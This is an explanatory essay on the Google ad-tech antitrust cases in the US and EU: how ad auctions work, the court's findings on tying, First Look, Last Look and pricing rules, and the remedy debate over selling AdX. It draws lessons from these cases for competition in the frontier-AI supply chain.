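# Lessons from ad-tech antitrust for concentration in frontier AI

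## Ad tech, the AI supply chain and competition law

Ad tech, short for advertising technology, is the software that sells the advertising space on a web page while the page loads. Google owns the leading product at almost every stage of that sale. In April 2025 a US federal court in Virginia held that Google had illegally monopolised two of the stages, and five months later the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined the company for favouring its own services. In the US case, the Department of Justice wanted Google to sell part of the business, but Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale in September 2026 and instead imposed conduct rules for six years, as Montoya recounts in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026).

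Only a few companies can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and most of them depend on a small number of suppliers for chips and data centres. Some of those suppliers also build models. Ad tech is a well-documented case of a company owning several links in a supply chain on which its rivals also depended, so it is an obvious place to look for lessons. How far those lessons apply to AI depends on how similar the two supply chains are and on what competition law forbids.

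### How an ad reaches a page

When someone opens a newspaper article online, the browser asks the publisher ad server to fill an empty box on the page. This server is the program the newspaper uses to manage and sell its ad space. (In ad tech, a publisher is anyone who runs a website with ads.) The request includes the size of the box, the address of the page and some information about the reader, typically a cookie and a rough location.

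The ad server checks the campaigns that the newspaper has sold directly to advertisers. Few sites can fill all their space that way, so the server also offers the box to an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions ad space one showing, or impression, at a time. The exchange sends details of the impression to buying tools, the programs that hold advertisers' budgets and instructions. Each tool estimates what the impression is worth to its clients and returns a bid within a fraction of a second. The exchange takes the highest bid, subtracts its fee and reports the remainder to the ad server. If that sum beats the alternatives, the browser fetches and displays the winning ad.

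The ad industry quotes prices per thousand impressions, or CPM (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand). A $10 CPM is one cent per impression. Many small advertisers prefer to pay per click, so the buying tool converts their price to a CPM. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $2 for a click, and the tool estimates that one reader in 200 will click. Each impression is worth $2 ÷ 200, or one cent, which is a $10 CPM. If the tool keeps 15%, it bids $8.50 in the exchange. If the exchange keeps 20%, the newspaper receives $6.80 and pays a small ad server fee from that. Intermediaries therefore keep at least $3.20 of the shop's $10.

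The 15% is illustrative, but Google's exchange really does take 20% of each transaction. Judge Brinkema found this take rate higher than a competitive market would allow, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025). At 10%, the newspaper in the example would get $7.65, an eighth more for the same ad. Publishers do not always notice the difference. Elizabeth Douglas, the chief executive of the how-to site wikiHow, testified for Google that she spends little time thinking about exchange fees, because the auction compares bids after fees are deducted. Another witness replied that a lower fee still brings publishers more money: "That's just math." That is true if advertisers keep bidding the same amounts. In practice, publishers and advertisers would probably split the saving, since economic testimony in the case indicated that they share the cost of the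 high fee.

These sums matter to newspapers. The ads in question are open-web display ads, the banners and boxes on ordinary websites, not ads inside Facebook or beside search results. A Daily Mail executive told the court that they bring in 50–60% of its digital revenue.

A publisher can also take bids from several exchanges at once through header bidding, usually with the open-source software Prebid. An exchange that charged 10% could then return a higher net bid than one that charged 20%, and win. That should push fees down if the exchanges can reach the same advertisers and the ad server treats their bids alike. Google had influence over both conditions. It owns the ad server DFP (originally DoubleClick for Publishers), the exchange AdX, and two buying tools: Google Ads (formerly AdWords), which serves millions of mostly small advertisers, and DV360, which serves large ones. Google once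 compared the arrangement to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange, in a passage that the US Department of Justice put before the judge.

### The AI supply chain

The same exercise works for a question typed into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The app sends the question to a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. The data centre often belongs to a cloud company, which rents out computing. For current information, the assistant may first fetch web pages through a search engine and give them to the model with the question, which engineers call grounding. The app then shows the answer on the user's phone or browser.

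Money moves in the other direction here too. Consumers pay a monthly subscription or nothing. Businesses that build a model into their own products pay by the token, a fragment of a word. The developer rents chips from a cloud company by the hour or under multi-year contracts. The cloud company buys many of those chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and Nvidia pays manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

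Much of the cost of a frontier model comes before anyone uses it, because training takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months on an enormous body of text, code and images. That cost is the same whether the model serves a thousand people or a hundred million, so a developer with more users has a lower training cost per user. Ad exchange software is cheap by comparison, and the hard part for a newcomer is attracting enough advertisers and publishers to the same exchange.

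The market for training data is the least orderly in the AI supply chain. Developers gathered much of their data from the public web without paying. They also license some, generate some with other models and learn from their own users' conversations. A licence can be worth a lot to a website's owner. Google's content licence provided 10–15% of wikiHow's yearly revenue, as the US Department of Justice pointed out when it questioned how independent Douglas's evidence was. The department added that this dependence would probably grow because generative AI was hurting the site's advertising income. So publishers that earn money through the ad tech stack also supply content at an early stage of the AI chain.

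People reach an assistant at the last stage of the AI supply chain, through its own app, a search page, a browser, a messaging service or the button on a phone. A company that controls one of these can put its own assistant there.

As of late 2026, several firms work in more than one layer, and Google works in all of them. It designs its own AI chips, rents them out through Google Cloud, maintains an index of the web, trains the Gemini models and offers them through Search, Chrome and Android. Amazon and Microsoft run the two largest clouds, and both design chips and train models. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and each lab buys computing from its investor. Nvidia releases its own models as well as chips. Meta trains models and owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. OpenAI and Anthropic started as model developers and now have popular assistants, but they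 still rent much of their computing from companies with competing models.

The AI supply chain has no real counterpart to the ad exchange. A business normally chooses a model and sends its requests directly to it, without an auction for each one, so there is less room for an auctioneer to secretly tilt the result. The two industries are similar in that some customers have to buy from a competitor.

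### What the law forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, makes it unlawful to monopolise a market. Under the Supreme Court's standard test, from a 1966 case against the alarm company Grinnell, a firm breaks this law if it holds monopoly power in a relevant market and acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck.

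Monopoly power is the lasting ability to raise prices or worsen quality without losing most customers. Courts usually infer it from a large market share that newcomers cannot easily erode, so much depends on how the market is defined. The relevant market is the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. If ads on social networks are a good substitute for ads on news sites, Google's share of ad tech shrinks. AI has already raised a similar dispute in search. Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on Google Search, from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, noted that tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they used to put to a search engine, but found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines.

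The other half of the test is conduct, because a firm does not break the law merely by holding 90% of a market or charging high prices. The government has to show exclusionary conduct, meaning conduct that harms competition itself and does more than beat rivals on quality or price. It does not have to prove that the monopoly would have collapsed without that conduct. In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled against Microsoft, which had blocked rival software from reaching users. The court said it was enough that the conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to keeping the monopoly. It reasoned that nobody can reconstruct how a technology would have developed without the misconduct, and that the firm that created this uncertainty should bear the consequences.

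Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position. The EU courts define dominance as the power to act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Holding such a position is lawful, as it is in the US. Unlike Section 2 of the Sherman Act, Article 102 also covers exploitation, such as unfairly high prices. But it applies only to firms that are already dominant when they commit the abuse, while Section 2 also covers firms that gain a monopoly by unlawful means. The European Commission decides cases itself, subject to appeal, whereas the US Department of Justice has to sue and persuade a judge.

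Both systems need a theory of harm, an account of how the conduct damages competition. Many of the theories in the Google cases involve foreclosure, which means denying rivals the customers, inputs or scale they need to compete. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, so rivals received fewer queries and less of the data that would have improved their results.

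A firm can foreclose rivals through tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Google did this when it made publishers use DFP to get full access to the bids in AdX. A cloud company that reserved scarce chips for customers who also took its own model would be doing something similar. Self-preferencing is a looser category, in which a platform owner favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform. In 2024 the EU's highest court accepted, in a case about Google's shopping service, that this can be an abuse in some circumstances. US courts are warier because they seldom require a firm to treat competitors as well as it treats itself. In the search case, Judge Mehta saw no legal or factual basis for a ban on self-preferencing.

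### What a remedy is for

A court that finds an antitrust violation can impose a structural remedy, which changes ownership, usually through the sale of a business, or a behavioural remedy, which sets rules of conduct. These rules can be prohibitions or duties to do something new, a distinction that the think tank ITIF (2025) commended Judge Mehta for drawing. His order bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and requires it to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He rejected the request for a structural remedy, the sale of Chrome.

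The US Department of Justice lists four aims for a remedy in a monopolisation case, all from the D.C. Circuit's Microsoft ruling, which drew in turn on older Supreme Court decisions. The remedy should:

1. free the market from the anticompetitive conduct;
2. end the illegal monopoly;
3. deny the defendant the fruits of its violation;
4. leave no practices in place that are likely to produce a monopoly again.

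The fruits of an antitrust violation can be money, but in digital markets they are often data and scale, so an order to share data can count as taking them away.

Judge Mehta's main text lists only three of the four aims of a monopoly remedy. He mentions the other, ending the monopoly, in a footnote, where he notes that the judge who handled the Microsoft case in 2002 thought it an improper goal there. He left the point open because the plaintiffs before him did not rely on that aim and he had other reasons to refuse a break-up. In the ad tech case the Justice Department did rely on it, and stressed that Google had unlawfully acquired its monopolies, not merely protected them. Conduct rules can plausibly serve the other three aims, but a court that takes the aim of ending the monopoly literally will find it hard to order anything less than a sale.

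Break-ups also need stronger proof of causation than the inference that suffices for liability. The Microsoft ruling requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the market power. Google argued that plaintiffs therefore had to show it would have lost its monopoly without the illegal contracts, and that any remedy beyond a ban on those contracts required the same proof. Judge Mehta rejected that reading, partly because the appeals court had sent the Microsoft break-up back for reconsideration even though nobody had proved that Microsoft would have lost its monopoly without its illegal conduct. Courts have traditionally ordered break-ups where the monopoly came from a merger or acquisition, or where milder measures would fail.

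A remedy may not be designed to punish or to help a particular competitor. After the Microsoft ruling, some states asked the court to make the company distribute Java, one of the technologies it had blocked. The court refused and called the idea "market engineering". An order giving one named AI lab cheap access to chips would face the same objection, but an order with terms open to any qualified lab might overcome it.

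Judges also worry about their own competence to supervise remedies. In a 2021 case about college athletes, the Supreme Court warned that an antitrust court is unlikely to be good at enforcing a detailed decree day by day. Judge Mehta cited the warning as a reason for caution over remedies in general, while the Justice Department cited it in the ad tech case as a reason to break Google up. The Department argued that ad auctions run on software outsiders cannot inspect, so conduct rules would need constant policing against Google's own interests, whereas a single sale would change those interests. But a judge would have to be satisfied that the sale will work before anyone has tried it.

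## How Google monopolised ad tech: the US liability ruling

Google bought its way into the publisher side of advertising. By 2007 it ran the world's largest ad network, and more than a million advertisers used AdWords, which had started in 2000 as a tool for buying ads beside search results. But Google was weak among large publishers, because they needed an ad server to manage many kinds of ad at once and DoubleClick owned the leading one. Google bought DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2008.

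Judge Brinkema recounts Google's purchase of DoubleClick in her opinion of 17 April 2025, which found Google liable (full text on FindLaw as *United States of America, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Google LLC, Defendant*). DoubleClick's ad server, DFP, had 60% of its market at the time and served nine of the ten biggest US websites. Google's general counsel told the board that the purchase would bring Google's own ad-serving products to market sooner and keep DoubleClick away from Microsoft, which would become "a major competitive threat" if it owned the company. The plaintiffs said Google had paid about $1 billion more than its own strategists thought DoubleClick was worth.

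DoubleClick also had a young ad exchange, AdX. After the purchase, Google adopted two policies that linked its advertisers to its new ad server. AdWords could bid only into AdX, with few exceptions, and AdX sent real-time bids only to publishers that used DFP.

Either policy alone would have left publishers some choice. If AdWords had bid only into AdX but AdX had worked with every ad server, a newspaper could have reached AdWords advertisers from whichever server it liked. If AdX had worked only with DFP but AdWords had bid everywhere, the newspaper could have reached those advertisers through another exchange. Under both policies, a newspaper that wanted live bids from AdWords had to use both AdX and DFP.

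Most large publishers wanted those bids. More than four million advertisers buy open-web display ads only through AdWords, and many are small businesses without the staff to run a more complicated tool. Google made small exceptions to both policies. From 2015, a programme called AWBid let some AdWords bids reach other exchanges, but it accounted for only about 3% of the impressions AdWords bought. A product called AdX Direct gave publishers without DFP a crude connection to AdX that lacked live bids and didn't show the price on offer. It brought in less than 2% of AdX's revenue, and a Google employee suggested that it existed partly as a "concept for antitrust".

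Publishers almost always use one ad server, since two would slow the page down and make it hard to forecast how much ad space is left to sell. Publishers that needed AdWords money therefore used DFP for all their ad serving. Switching was also hard. An executive at the newspaper group Gannett compared it to changing the tyres on a racing car mid-race and said it took a year.

The policies hurt Google's own advertisers, who could have found cheaper or better space on other exchanges. AdWords managers wanted to bid into every auction. But Google projected that doing so would lose AdX 20–30% of its publishers and DFP 20%, and the managers on the publisher side won the argument.

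### Changing the rules of the auction

Control of the ad server also let Google decide how exchanges competed inside it. Early ad servers offered each impression to one exchange after another until one met the publisher's minimum, or floor, price. Under a feature called First Look, DFP always offered the impression to AdX first, even if the publisher preferred a different order. AdX could also bid in real time, while other exchanges had to post fixed prices in advance.

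In Judge Brinkema's example, AdX offers $1.07 per thousand impressions, and two other exchanges have offered $1.10 and $1.08. If $1.07 meets the floor price, AdX wins before DFP checks the other offers. The publisher loses three cents per thousand impressions, and the advertiser who valued the space most doesn't get it. Publishers could not turn First Look off. By early 2014, AdX was winning 53% of the space that DFP put up for auction.

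In 2011 Google bought Admeld, a yield manager, a service that helped publishers choose among exchanges and networks based on price. Google had seen Admeld as a direct competitor that might come between it and publishers and make First Look unenforceable. It rebuilt some of Admeld's features inside AdX and DFP, and shut down a feature that passed live AdX prices to ad servers other than DFP. Some employees thought keeping that feature would take "minimal effort", but it would have removed one of the main reasons to choose DFP.

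In 2015 large publishers got round First Look by quickly adopting header bidding, which collects live bids before DFP makes its choice. It raised their revenue sharply, and a Google employee called it a "no-brainer" for them. Google kept AdX out of header bidding, and in 2018 it launched its own version, Open Bidding, inside DFP. Rival exchanges that used Open Bidding paid a 5% fee, shared their bid data with Google and could not pass on bids from their own buying tools.

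Header bidding had a weakness that Google could exploit. For AdX to compete with the winner of the outside auction, a publisher had to enter the winning bid in DFP as a floor price. AdX therefore had the price to beat and bid after everybody else, an advantage the industry called Last Look. In the judge's example, an AdX advertiser is willing to pay $1.50 and the best outside bid is $1.00. She wrote that the publisher would get $1.50 in a sealed auction. With Last Look, AdX could win with a bid of $1.01, which costs the publisher 49 cents. That is the most the publisher could lose, since bidders who pay their own bid in a sealed auction usually offer somewhat less than their limit, but any sealed bid above $1.01 would still have paid the publisher more.

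Google added to the advantage by varying its fee, a practice it called sell-side dynamic revenue share. Suppose an advertiser bids $1.25 in AdX, and the best outside bid would pay the publisher $1.05. At AdX's usual 20% fee, the publisher would get $1.00 from AdX, so the outside bid wins. At 15%, the publisher would get $1.0625, so AdX wins. Any fee below 16% would let AdX win, and AdX could choose one because it knew the outside bid.

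AdX could recover the discount where competition was weaker. Suppose the next impression also draws a bid of $1.25 in AdX, but the best outside bid is 80 cents. AdX can charge 25%, keep 31.25 cents, pay the publisher 93.75 cents and still win. Over the two sales, Google has kept 50 cents out of $2.50, or 20%. Compared with a flat fee, the publisher has gained 1.25 cents on the first sale and lost 6.25 cents on the second, and the rival exchange has lost a sale. AdX's average take rate stayed at about 20%, so a publisher who looked only at the average would not have noticed the change.

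Rivals could also vary their fees, but they didn't know what AdX would bid. A Google engineer pointed out that AdX could pay a lot when the exchange AppNexus bid high and little when it bid low, but AppNexus could not do the same. The engineer described the variable fee as "just yet another way for AdX to exploit the last look advantage".

In 2017 Google began Project Poirot, under which DV360, its buying tool for large advertisers, lowered the bids it sent to exchanges other than AdX. Under the first version, DV360 advertisers spent 9% more on AdX and 10% less on other exchanges. After the second version, in late 2018, DV360 cut some of its bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90%. AdX's main competitors lost an average of 15% of their revenue from DV360 advertisers. OpenX lost 40%, and its former chief executive testified that the loss contributed to the company laying off 45% of its staff.

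Poirot did some of the worst damage to rivals of any practice in the case, but Judge Brinkema did not count it as unlawful conduct. She explained in a footnote that DV360 was outside the markets she had found Google to monopolise, and that the evidence suggested Poirot was a reasonable way to protect advertisers from exchanges that ran unfair auctions. Buyers have good reason to bid less in auctions where they suspect overcharging, whoever owns the buying tool. The harm to OpenX was therefore not enough to make Poirot illegal.

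In 2019 Google gave up Last Look, partly because its staff worried about competition regulators. At the same time it introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher floor price for AdX than for other exchanges, or a higher one for AdWords than for other buying tools.

Many publishers had deliberately been setting higher floors for AdX. Suppose a newspaper's floor is $1.20 for AdX and $1.00 for everyone else. If AdX offers $1.10 and a rival offers $1.05, the rival wins, and the newspaper gives up five cents to avoid depending too much on Google. Google knew about this and described it as rational in an internal document. Some publishers also used high floors to keep out low-quality ads, which they associated with small AdWords advertisers. Under the new rules, publishers could no longer set higher floors for AdX than for its rivals, so AdX would win the newspaper's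 auction. They could still set higher floors for the rivals. Afterwards AdX won more impressions, and the Daily Mail's revenue per impression fell.

### Which markets

The federal government and eight states sued Google in January 2023, and nine more states joined later. The government also asked for damages, which gave it grounds for a jury trial. Google sent a cheque for $2,289,751, the full amount of damages with interest and trebling. This ended the damages claim, so Judge Brinkema heard the case without a jury in a three-week trial in September 2024.

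The plaintiffs alleged that Google had monopolised three markets for open-web display ads: publisher ad servers, ad exchanges and what they called advertiser ad networks, which mostly meant AdWords. Google argued that there was a single market for all the tools that help advertisers reach people online, including those for ads in apps and on social networks. Its share of that broader market would have been smaller.

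Google relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision about American Express. A card network serves shops and cardholders, and the Court held that a judge has to consider both groups together, because the network cannot sell a transaction to one without selling it to the other. Treating publishers and advertisers as a single market in the same way would have helped Google on harm as well as market share. First Look and Last Look cost publishers money, but they let some AdX advertisers buy space they would otherwise have lost or paid more for, and Google could have weighed that benefit against the publishers' losses.

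Judge Brinkema held that the American Express rule covers only platforms that sell to both sides at the same moment. An ad server sells services only to publishers. Equativ and Kevel offer ad servers without any buying tool, and The Trade Desk runs one of the largest buying tools without serving publishers, whereas no shop could use a card network that had no cardholders. She compared an ad server to the payment terminal on a shop counter, which helps card payments happen but does not compete with Visa. Google had argued in a California case in 2021 that its tools for publishers and advertisers were too distinct to belong in one market.

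Ad exchanges were a closer call because an exchange cannot complete a sale unless a publisher and an advertiser both use it. The judge therefore considered both groups when she assessed AdX's power. She still treated exchanges as a separate market, because no other tool can auction ad space in real time among all the main sources of bids.

The judge also had to decide whether ads outside the open web belonged in these markets. Publishers were the main customers for ad servers and exchanges, and a newspaper cannot fill the ad space on its website by selling space on Instagram. It also cannot easily move its readers to an app. A Daily Mail executive testified that about 2% of the paper's readers use its apps. The judge concluded that tools for social or in-app ads were poor substitutes from a publisher's point of view.

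The claim that Google monopolised advertiser ad networks failed because advertisers want to reach people and often don't mind where. The founder of a small beauty technology company told the court that she had moved money from AdWords to Instagram when the results there looked better. Google and Meta both sell tools that automatically shift an advertiser's budget between kinds of ad. It also didn't help the plaintiffs that their own expert, the economist Robin Lee, had never heard their term for the market before the lawsuit. Judge Brinkema saw some merit in the argument that small advertisers had few choices, but she could not accept a market that left out Instagram. The court therefore did not find that Google had a monopoly over advertisers, although the millions of them on AdWords were the main source of its power over publishers.

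### How much power Google had

Google's publisher ad server, DFP, handled 91% of open-web display impressions worldwide in 2022, and its share had been at least that high since 2018. Google's own estimates over the previous decade ranged from 84% to 90%. OpenX had left the business, Kevel had moved into other kinds of advertising, and Meta had abandoned a plan to build an ad server. When Google changed DFP in ways that publishers disliked, it kept 99 of its 100 biggest customers.

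Google had never used this position to raise DFP's price, which is between 1% and 2% of what a publisher earns from an ad, though it calculated that a 20% increase would add at least $40 million to net revenue. The plaintiffs argued that Google had instead made the product worse by removing options such as flexible floors. Judge Brinkema agreed with Google that a few unpopular changes did not prove that the whole product had deteriorated. She did not need that proof to find monopoly power, because Google's 91% share and the high barriers to entry were enough.

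Monopoly power was harder to establish for AdX. Lee estimated that it handled between 54% and 65% of transactions from 2018 to 2022, excluding countries such as China where Google's business faces heavy restrictions. Courts typically find monopoly power at a share of 70% or more, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, treats a share below 60% as strong evidence against it. Google wanted the judge to count only the US, where AdX's share was lower, or to measure fees instead of transactions. She refused both and pointed out that the next-largest exchange had 6%, but she based her finding of monopoly power mainly on price.

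AdX charged 20% for more than a decade while rivals lowered their fees to about 10%. Only six of its 3,815 largest publisher customers had a discount. In 2017 a Google product director noted that exchange margins were falling fast because the technology had become a commodity. Another executive did not think there was "20% of value in comparing two bids". Google considered cutting the fee after header bidding spread, but an internal study found that the extra business would not make up for the lost profit. Index Exchange, a rival, cut its own fee, at one point to zero, but won hardly any additional auctions.

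Google answered that it had charged 20% before it allegedly had a monopoly, and that a firm with monopoly power would have raised the price. It also complained that Lee had never calculated a competitive price or allowed for AdX's quality. The missing benchmark was a gap in Lee's analysis, since a better exchange could fairly charge more. But Google's employees didn't think the quality was worth 20%, and the judge reasoned that a price can become too high if it stays the same while costs and rivals' prices fall. One executive wrote that if AdWords bought freely through other exchanges, "I think the 20% would crater."

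### What was illegal

The plaintiffs first argued that Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld were exclusionary, but Judge Brinkema rejected this argument. When Google bought DoubleClick, it had no monopoly in these markets and faced strong competition from Microsoft and Yahoo. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, had cleared that deal by four votes to one, and the Justice Department had reviewed the Admeld deal and let it through. The judge also accepted that Google had used Admeld's engineers and technology to improve AdX.

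Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* noted at the time that these findings set a high bar for breaking up the ad business.

The link between AdX and DFP was illegal in its own right. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade, courts treat a tie as illegal without a full inquiry into its effects if the plaintiff proves four things: the products are separate, the seller makes customers take one to get the other, the seller has enough power over the product customers want, and the tie affects a substantial amount of business. Here publishers wanted AdX, and Google made them take DFP to get it.

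Google denied imposing the condition, arguing that publishers could use AdX with another ad server or DFP without AdX. Judge Brinkema replied that an exchange exists to supply live bids and that AdX without them was hardly an exchange. Since publishers can use only one ad server in practice, Google was in effect telling them that they would lose AdX's live bids if they chose a rival's server. Google had also combined the two products under the name Google Ad Manager in 2018, but they remained separate products because publishers still had separate uses for each.

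She found that the tie also violated Section 2, because it helped Google get and keep its monopoly in ad servers. James Avery, who founded the former Google competitor Kevel, wrote in 2019 that publishers who wanted another ad server would lose a chunk of their AdX revenue if they switched.

The judge then considered First Look, Last Look, the variable fee and Unified Pricing Rules together with the tie, without asking whether each would have been illegal by itself. The Fourth Circuit had held in 2024, in a case about the power company Duke Energy, that courts should assess a complicated exclusionary campaign as a whole. This approach helped the plaintiffs in the Google case. The judge wrote that First Look might have been a permissible design choice for a firm without monopoly power, but Google used it on publishers who could not leave.

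### The refusal-to-deal defence

Google's main legal defence was that it had no duty to help its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had given its rivals poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It said firms are generally free to choose whom they deal with, because forced sharing weakens the incentive to build something valuable, requires judges to set prices and terms, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which can lead to collusion. Google argued that AdX, AdWords and DFP were its own infrastructure, so it could decide how they connected to anyone else's.

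The Court had left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case in which the largest ski company in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with its smaller competitor. The company had given up profitable sales to hurt that competitor in the long run.

Judge Brinkema held that *Trinko* did not apply. Verizon had allegedly refused to help its rivals, while Google had imposed conditions on its own customers. Google sold publishers access to AdX, but sold the useful version only to those who also took DFP. The Supreme Court had said in a 1992 case against Kodak that the freedom to refuse a deal does not cover such a condition. She added that regulators already required Verizon to share its network, while ad tech had no such regulation. Google's conduct also looked more like the ski company's in *Aspen Skiing*, because Google had shut down a working Admeld feature and kept AdWords off other exchanges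 against the wishes of the people who ran AdWords.

The distinction between refusing a rival and restricting a customer is blurry, because almost any refusal to connect two products could also count as a restriction on the customers who want to use them together. When Google declines to send AdX bids to Kevel's ad server, it hurts both Kevel and any publisher that uses Kevel. The argument that Google restricted its customers is strongest for the tie, because Google sold AdX to these publishers and attached a condition to the sale. It is weaker for First Look, which was closer to plain self-preferencing. In AI, a cloud company that simply declined to rent chips to a competing lab could likewise rely on *Trinko* more easily than one that tied its chips to its own model.

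### Google's justifications

A monopolist can still escape liability if it had good business reasons for what it did. Google said that keeping its products together reduced fraud, malware and delays in loading ads. But its own documents showed that the AdWords team, which was responsible for keeping advertisers away from fraudulent sites, had pushed to buy on most other exchanges because their levels of spam and fraud were acceptable and comparable to AdX's. Publishers and competitors also testified that AdX was no safer than other reputable exchanges. The judge concluded that the safety reasons were either a pretext or incidental, and that the harm far outweighed any valid justification they offered.

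Google's argument about revenue was stronger. Adding AdX's live bids to the old list of fixed prices did increase publishers' income substantially, as the plaintiffs' own economist acknowledged. But the plaintiffs objected to AdX going first, not to the live bids. Live bidding didn't require AdX to go first, and that advantage left publishers with less than they would have earned in a fair auction.

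Google defended Last Look by arguing that a publisher using header bidding could decline to ask AdX for a bid, and so would ask only when doing so was profitable. Judge Brinkema called this a Hobson's choice, because no large publisher could afford to give up AdWords. A publisher may well earn more with AdX and Last Look than without AdX, which was Google's comparison, and still earn less than it would if AdX had to bid without seeing the other offers, which was the court's.

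Google argued that the variable fee helped sell ad space that would otherwise have gone empty. That can happen, since a lower fee sometimes lifts a bid above the publisher's floor. But the judge found that Google's main purpose was to outbid rivals with the help of Last Look, and the engineer's remark about exploiting the advantage supported her finding. Google said Unified Pricing Rules simplified auctions and put everyone on the same footing. But the AdX team, which saw the end of Last Look as an opportunity, had asked for the limits on publishers' floor prices. The rules also let publishers set higher floors for Google's rivals than for AdX, which rules meant to treat all exchanges equally would have prevented.

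Google's last argument was that all of this was product design, which judges are reluctant to second-guess. Judge Brinkema accepted the general principle but held that it does not protect a design that coerces customers and blocks competition. She also held that tying two products together is not a design choice merely because the seller does it in software.

Much of the evidence about Google's motives came from internal emails and presentations, which the judge could compare with employees' testimony at trial. Other evidence was lost because Google's chat system deleted messages by default, even after the government had started investigating. Employees also marked ordinary emails as confidential legal advice. The plaintiffs asked the judge to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. She said the conduct might well deserve a penalty, but she did not decide the question because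 she had enough evidence without the chats.

After the ruling, Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice-president for regulatory affairs, stressed that the court had cleared the company's advertiser tools and acquisitions. She disputed the findings about its publisher tools, saying publishers choose them because they are "simple, affordable and effective", as AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly* (2025) reported. Google has since appealed. In October 2026 Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers asked a federal judge in New York not to let Google use the appeal to delay the trial of their own claims, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

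## The US remedy: conduct rules instead of a sale

After the liability ruling, Judge Brinkema held a second trial, from 22 September to 6 October 2025, on remedies for Google's two monopolies. The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year. It also wanted Google, in the same period, to publish DFP's final auction logic, the code that makes the last choice between the ads competing for a space, and hand it to a neutral administrator such as Prebid.org, the group behind Prebid. If competition had not returned after three years, Google might also have to sell the rest of DFP. These deadlines come from *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, a report by the advertising trade publication PPC Land. The government also asked for conduct rules under supervision lasting ten years according to PPC Land, or 15 according to Montoya.

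The case for selling AdX rested on Google's incentives. Google collects an exchange fee when AdWords buys through AdX but not when it buys elsewhere, so Google has a reason to keep AdWords' spending away from other exchanges. Selling AdX would remove that reason. Robin Lee, the government's economist, expected that after a sale AdWords would bid more widely and DFP would stop favouring one exchange over the others.

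Google (2025) argued in its post-trial brief that publishers could just as easily lose AdWords' money. Google owns YouTube, and AdWords advertisers now buy half as many open-web impressions as in 2019 because they have moved spending to sites such as YouTube. Lee based his prediction on how other buying tools behave, but the comparison is weak on this point because an independent buying tool has no YouTube to favour.

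Publishers cannot see why DFP picks one ad over another, and the government said publishing the auction code would let them check. It would also save a rival ad server from writing that code itself. Google answered that the government's definition of the code covered much more than the last step of an auction, and that one of the functions would need 15 to 45 minutes of data processing for a single ad request if it ran outside DFP. A Daily Mail executive suggested running the published code inside DFP, where the data already is. Google's technical expert, Jason Nieh, said this made no engineering sense. James Avery of Kevel, whose customers were supposed to benefit, testified that the open code would "not directly" help them.

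### Would Google follow the rules?

Google offered its own conduct rules, and most of the trial was about whether they would be enough. According to the US Department of Justice, all but one of the outside industry witnesses said that competition would not return while Google kept both DFP and AdX. The exception was Elizabeth Douglas of wikiHow, which has a Google content licence. Google told the judge that all of the government's fact witnesses had agreed its proposed rules would restore competition if Google followed them. Both accounts can be accurate, because most of these witnesses liked the rules but did not trust Google to follow them.

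Google's best evidence came from Lee, who agreed under questioning by the judge that she would not need to order a sale if he could be confident that Google would act "in complete good faith and follow an injunction". But he also warned that even a well-written order could fail because of delays or gaps in monitoring.

Some ways around the conduct rules could be hard to detect. AdX could answer requests from Prebid slightly more slowly than requests from DFP, so that its bids sometimes arrived too late. It could also send fewer bids to a rival ad server, or remove information that helps buyers judge what an impression is worth. Google's economist, Andres Lerner, discussed fifteen ways of recreating the effects of the illegal conduct and conceded that there might be others. One publisher expected Google to follow the wording of an order while evading its purpose.

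Google's rules closed off several ways of favoring its own ad server. It promised not to change AdX's fee, add delay, answer less often or send less information depending on whether a publisher used DFP, Prebid or another ad server. It also promised to show a monitor the source code. But Google might still find a way that the rules didn't cover. It had already moved from First Look to Last Look to Unified Pricing Rules as publishers and regulators objected to each.

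The government argued that fear alone could keep the market closed, because a rival won't spend money on an ad server, and a newspaper won't spend a year switching to one, if they think Google will find a new way to favour its own products. Andrew Casale, the head of Index Exchange, testified that rules would help but could not give "guaranteed certainty". But Rajeev Goel, who runs the exchange PubMatic, had told investors that a large part of Google's share would be "up for grabs in 2026", without assuming a sale. Though Goel had reason to sound optimistic to investors and worried in court, his remark suggests that rivals would compete under rules alone.

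Whether distrust can justify a break-up is also a legal question. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order to split Microsoft that the trial judge had based partly on the company being untrustworthy. Google also argued that breaking the rules would expose it to contempt of court and to private lawsuits seeking billions of dollars. The lawsuits became a greater threat during the case, when a New York court ruled in October 2025 that private plaintiffs there need not prove Google's conduct again.

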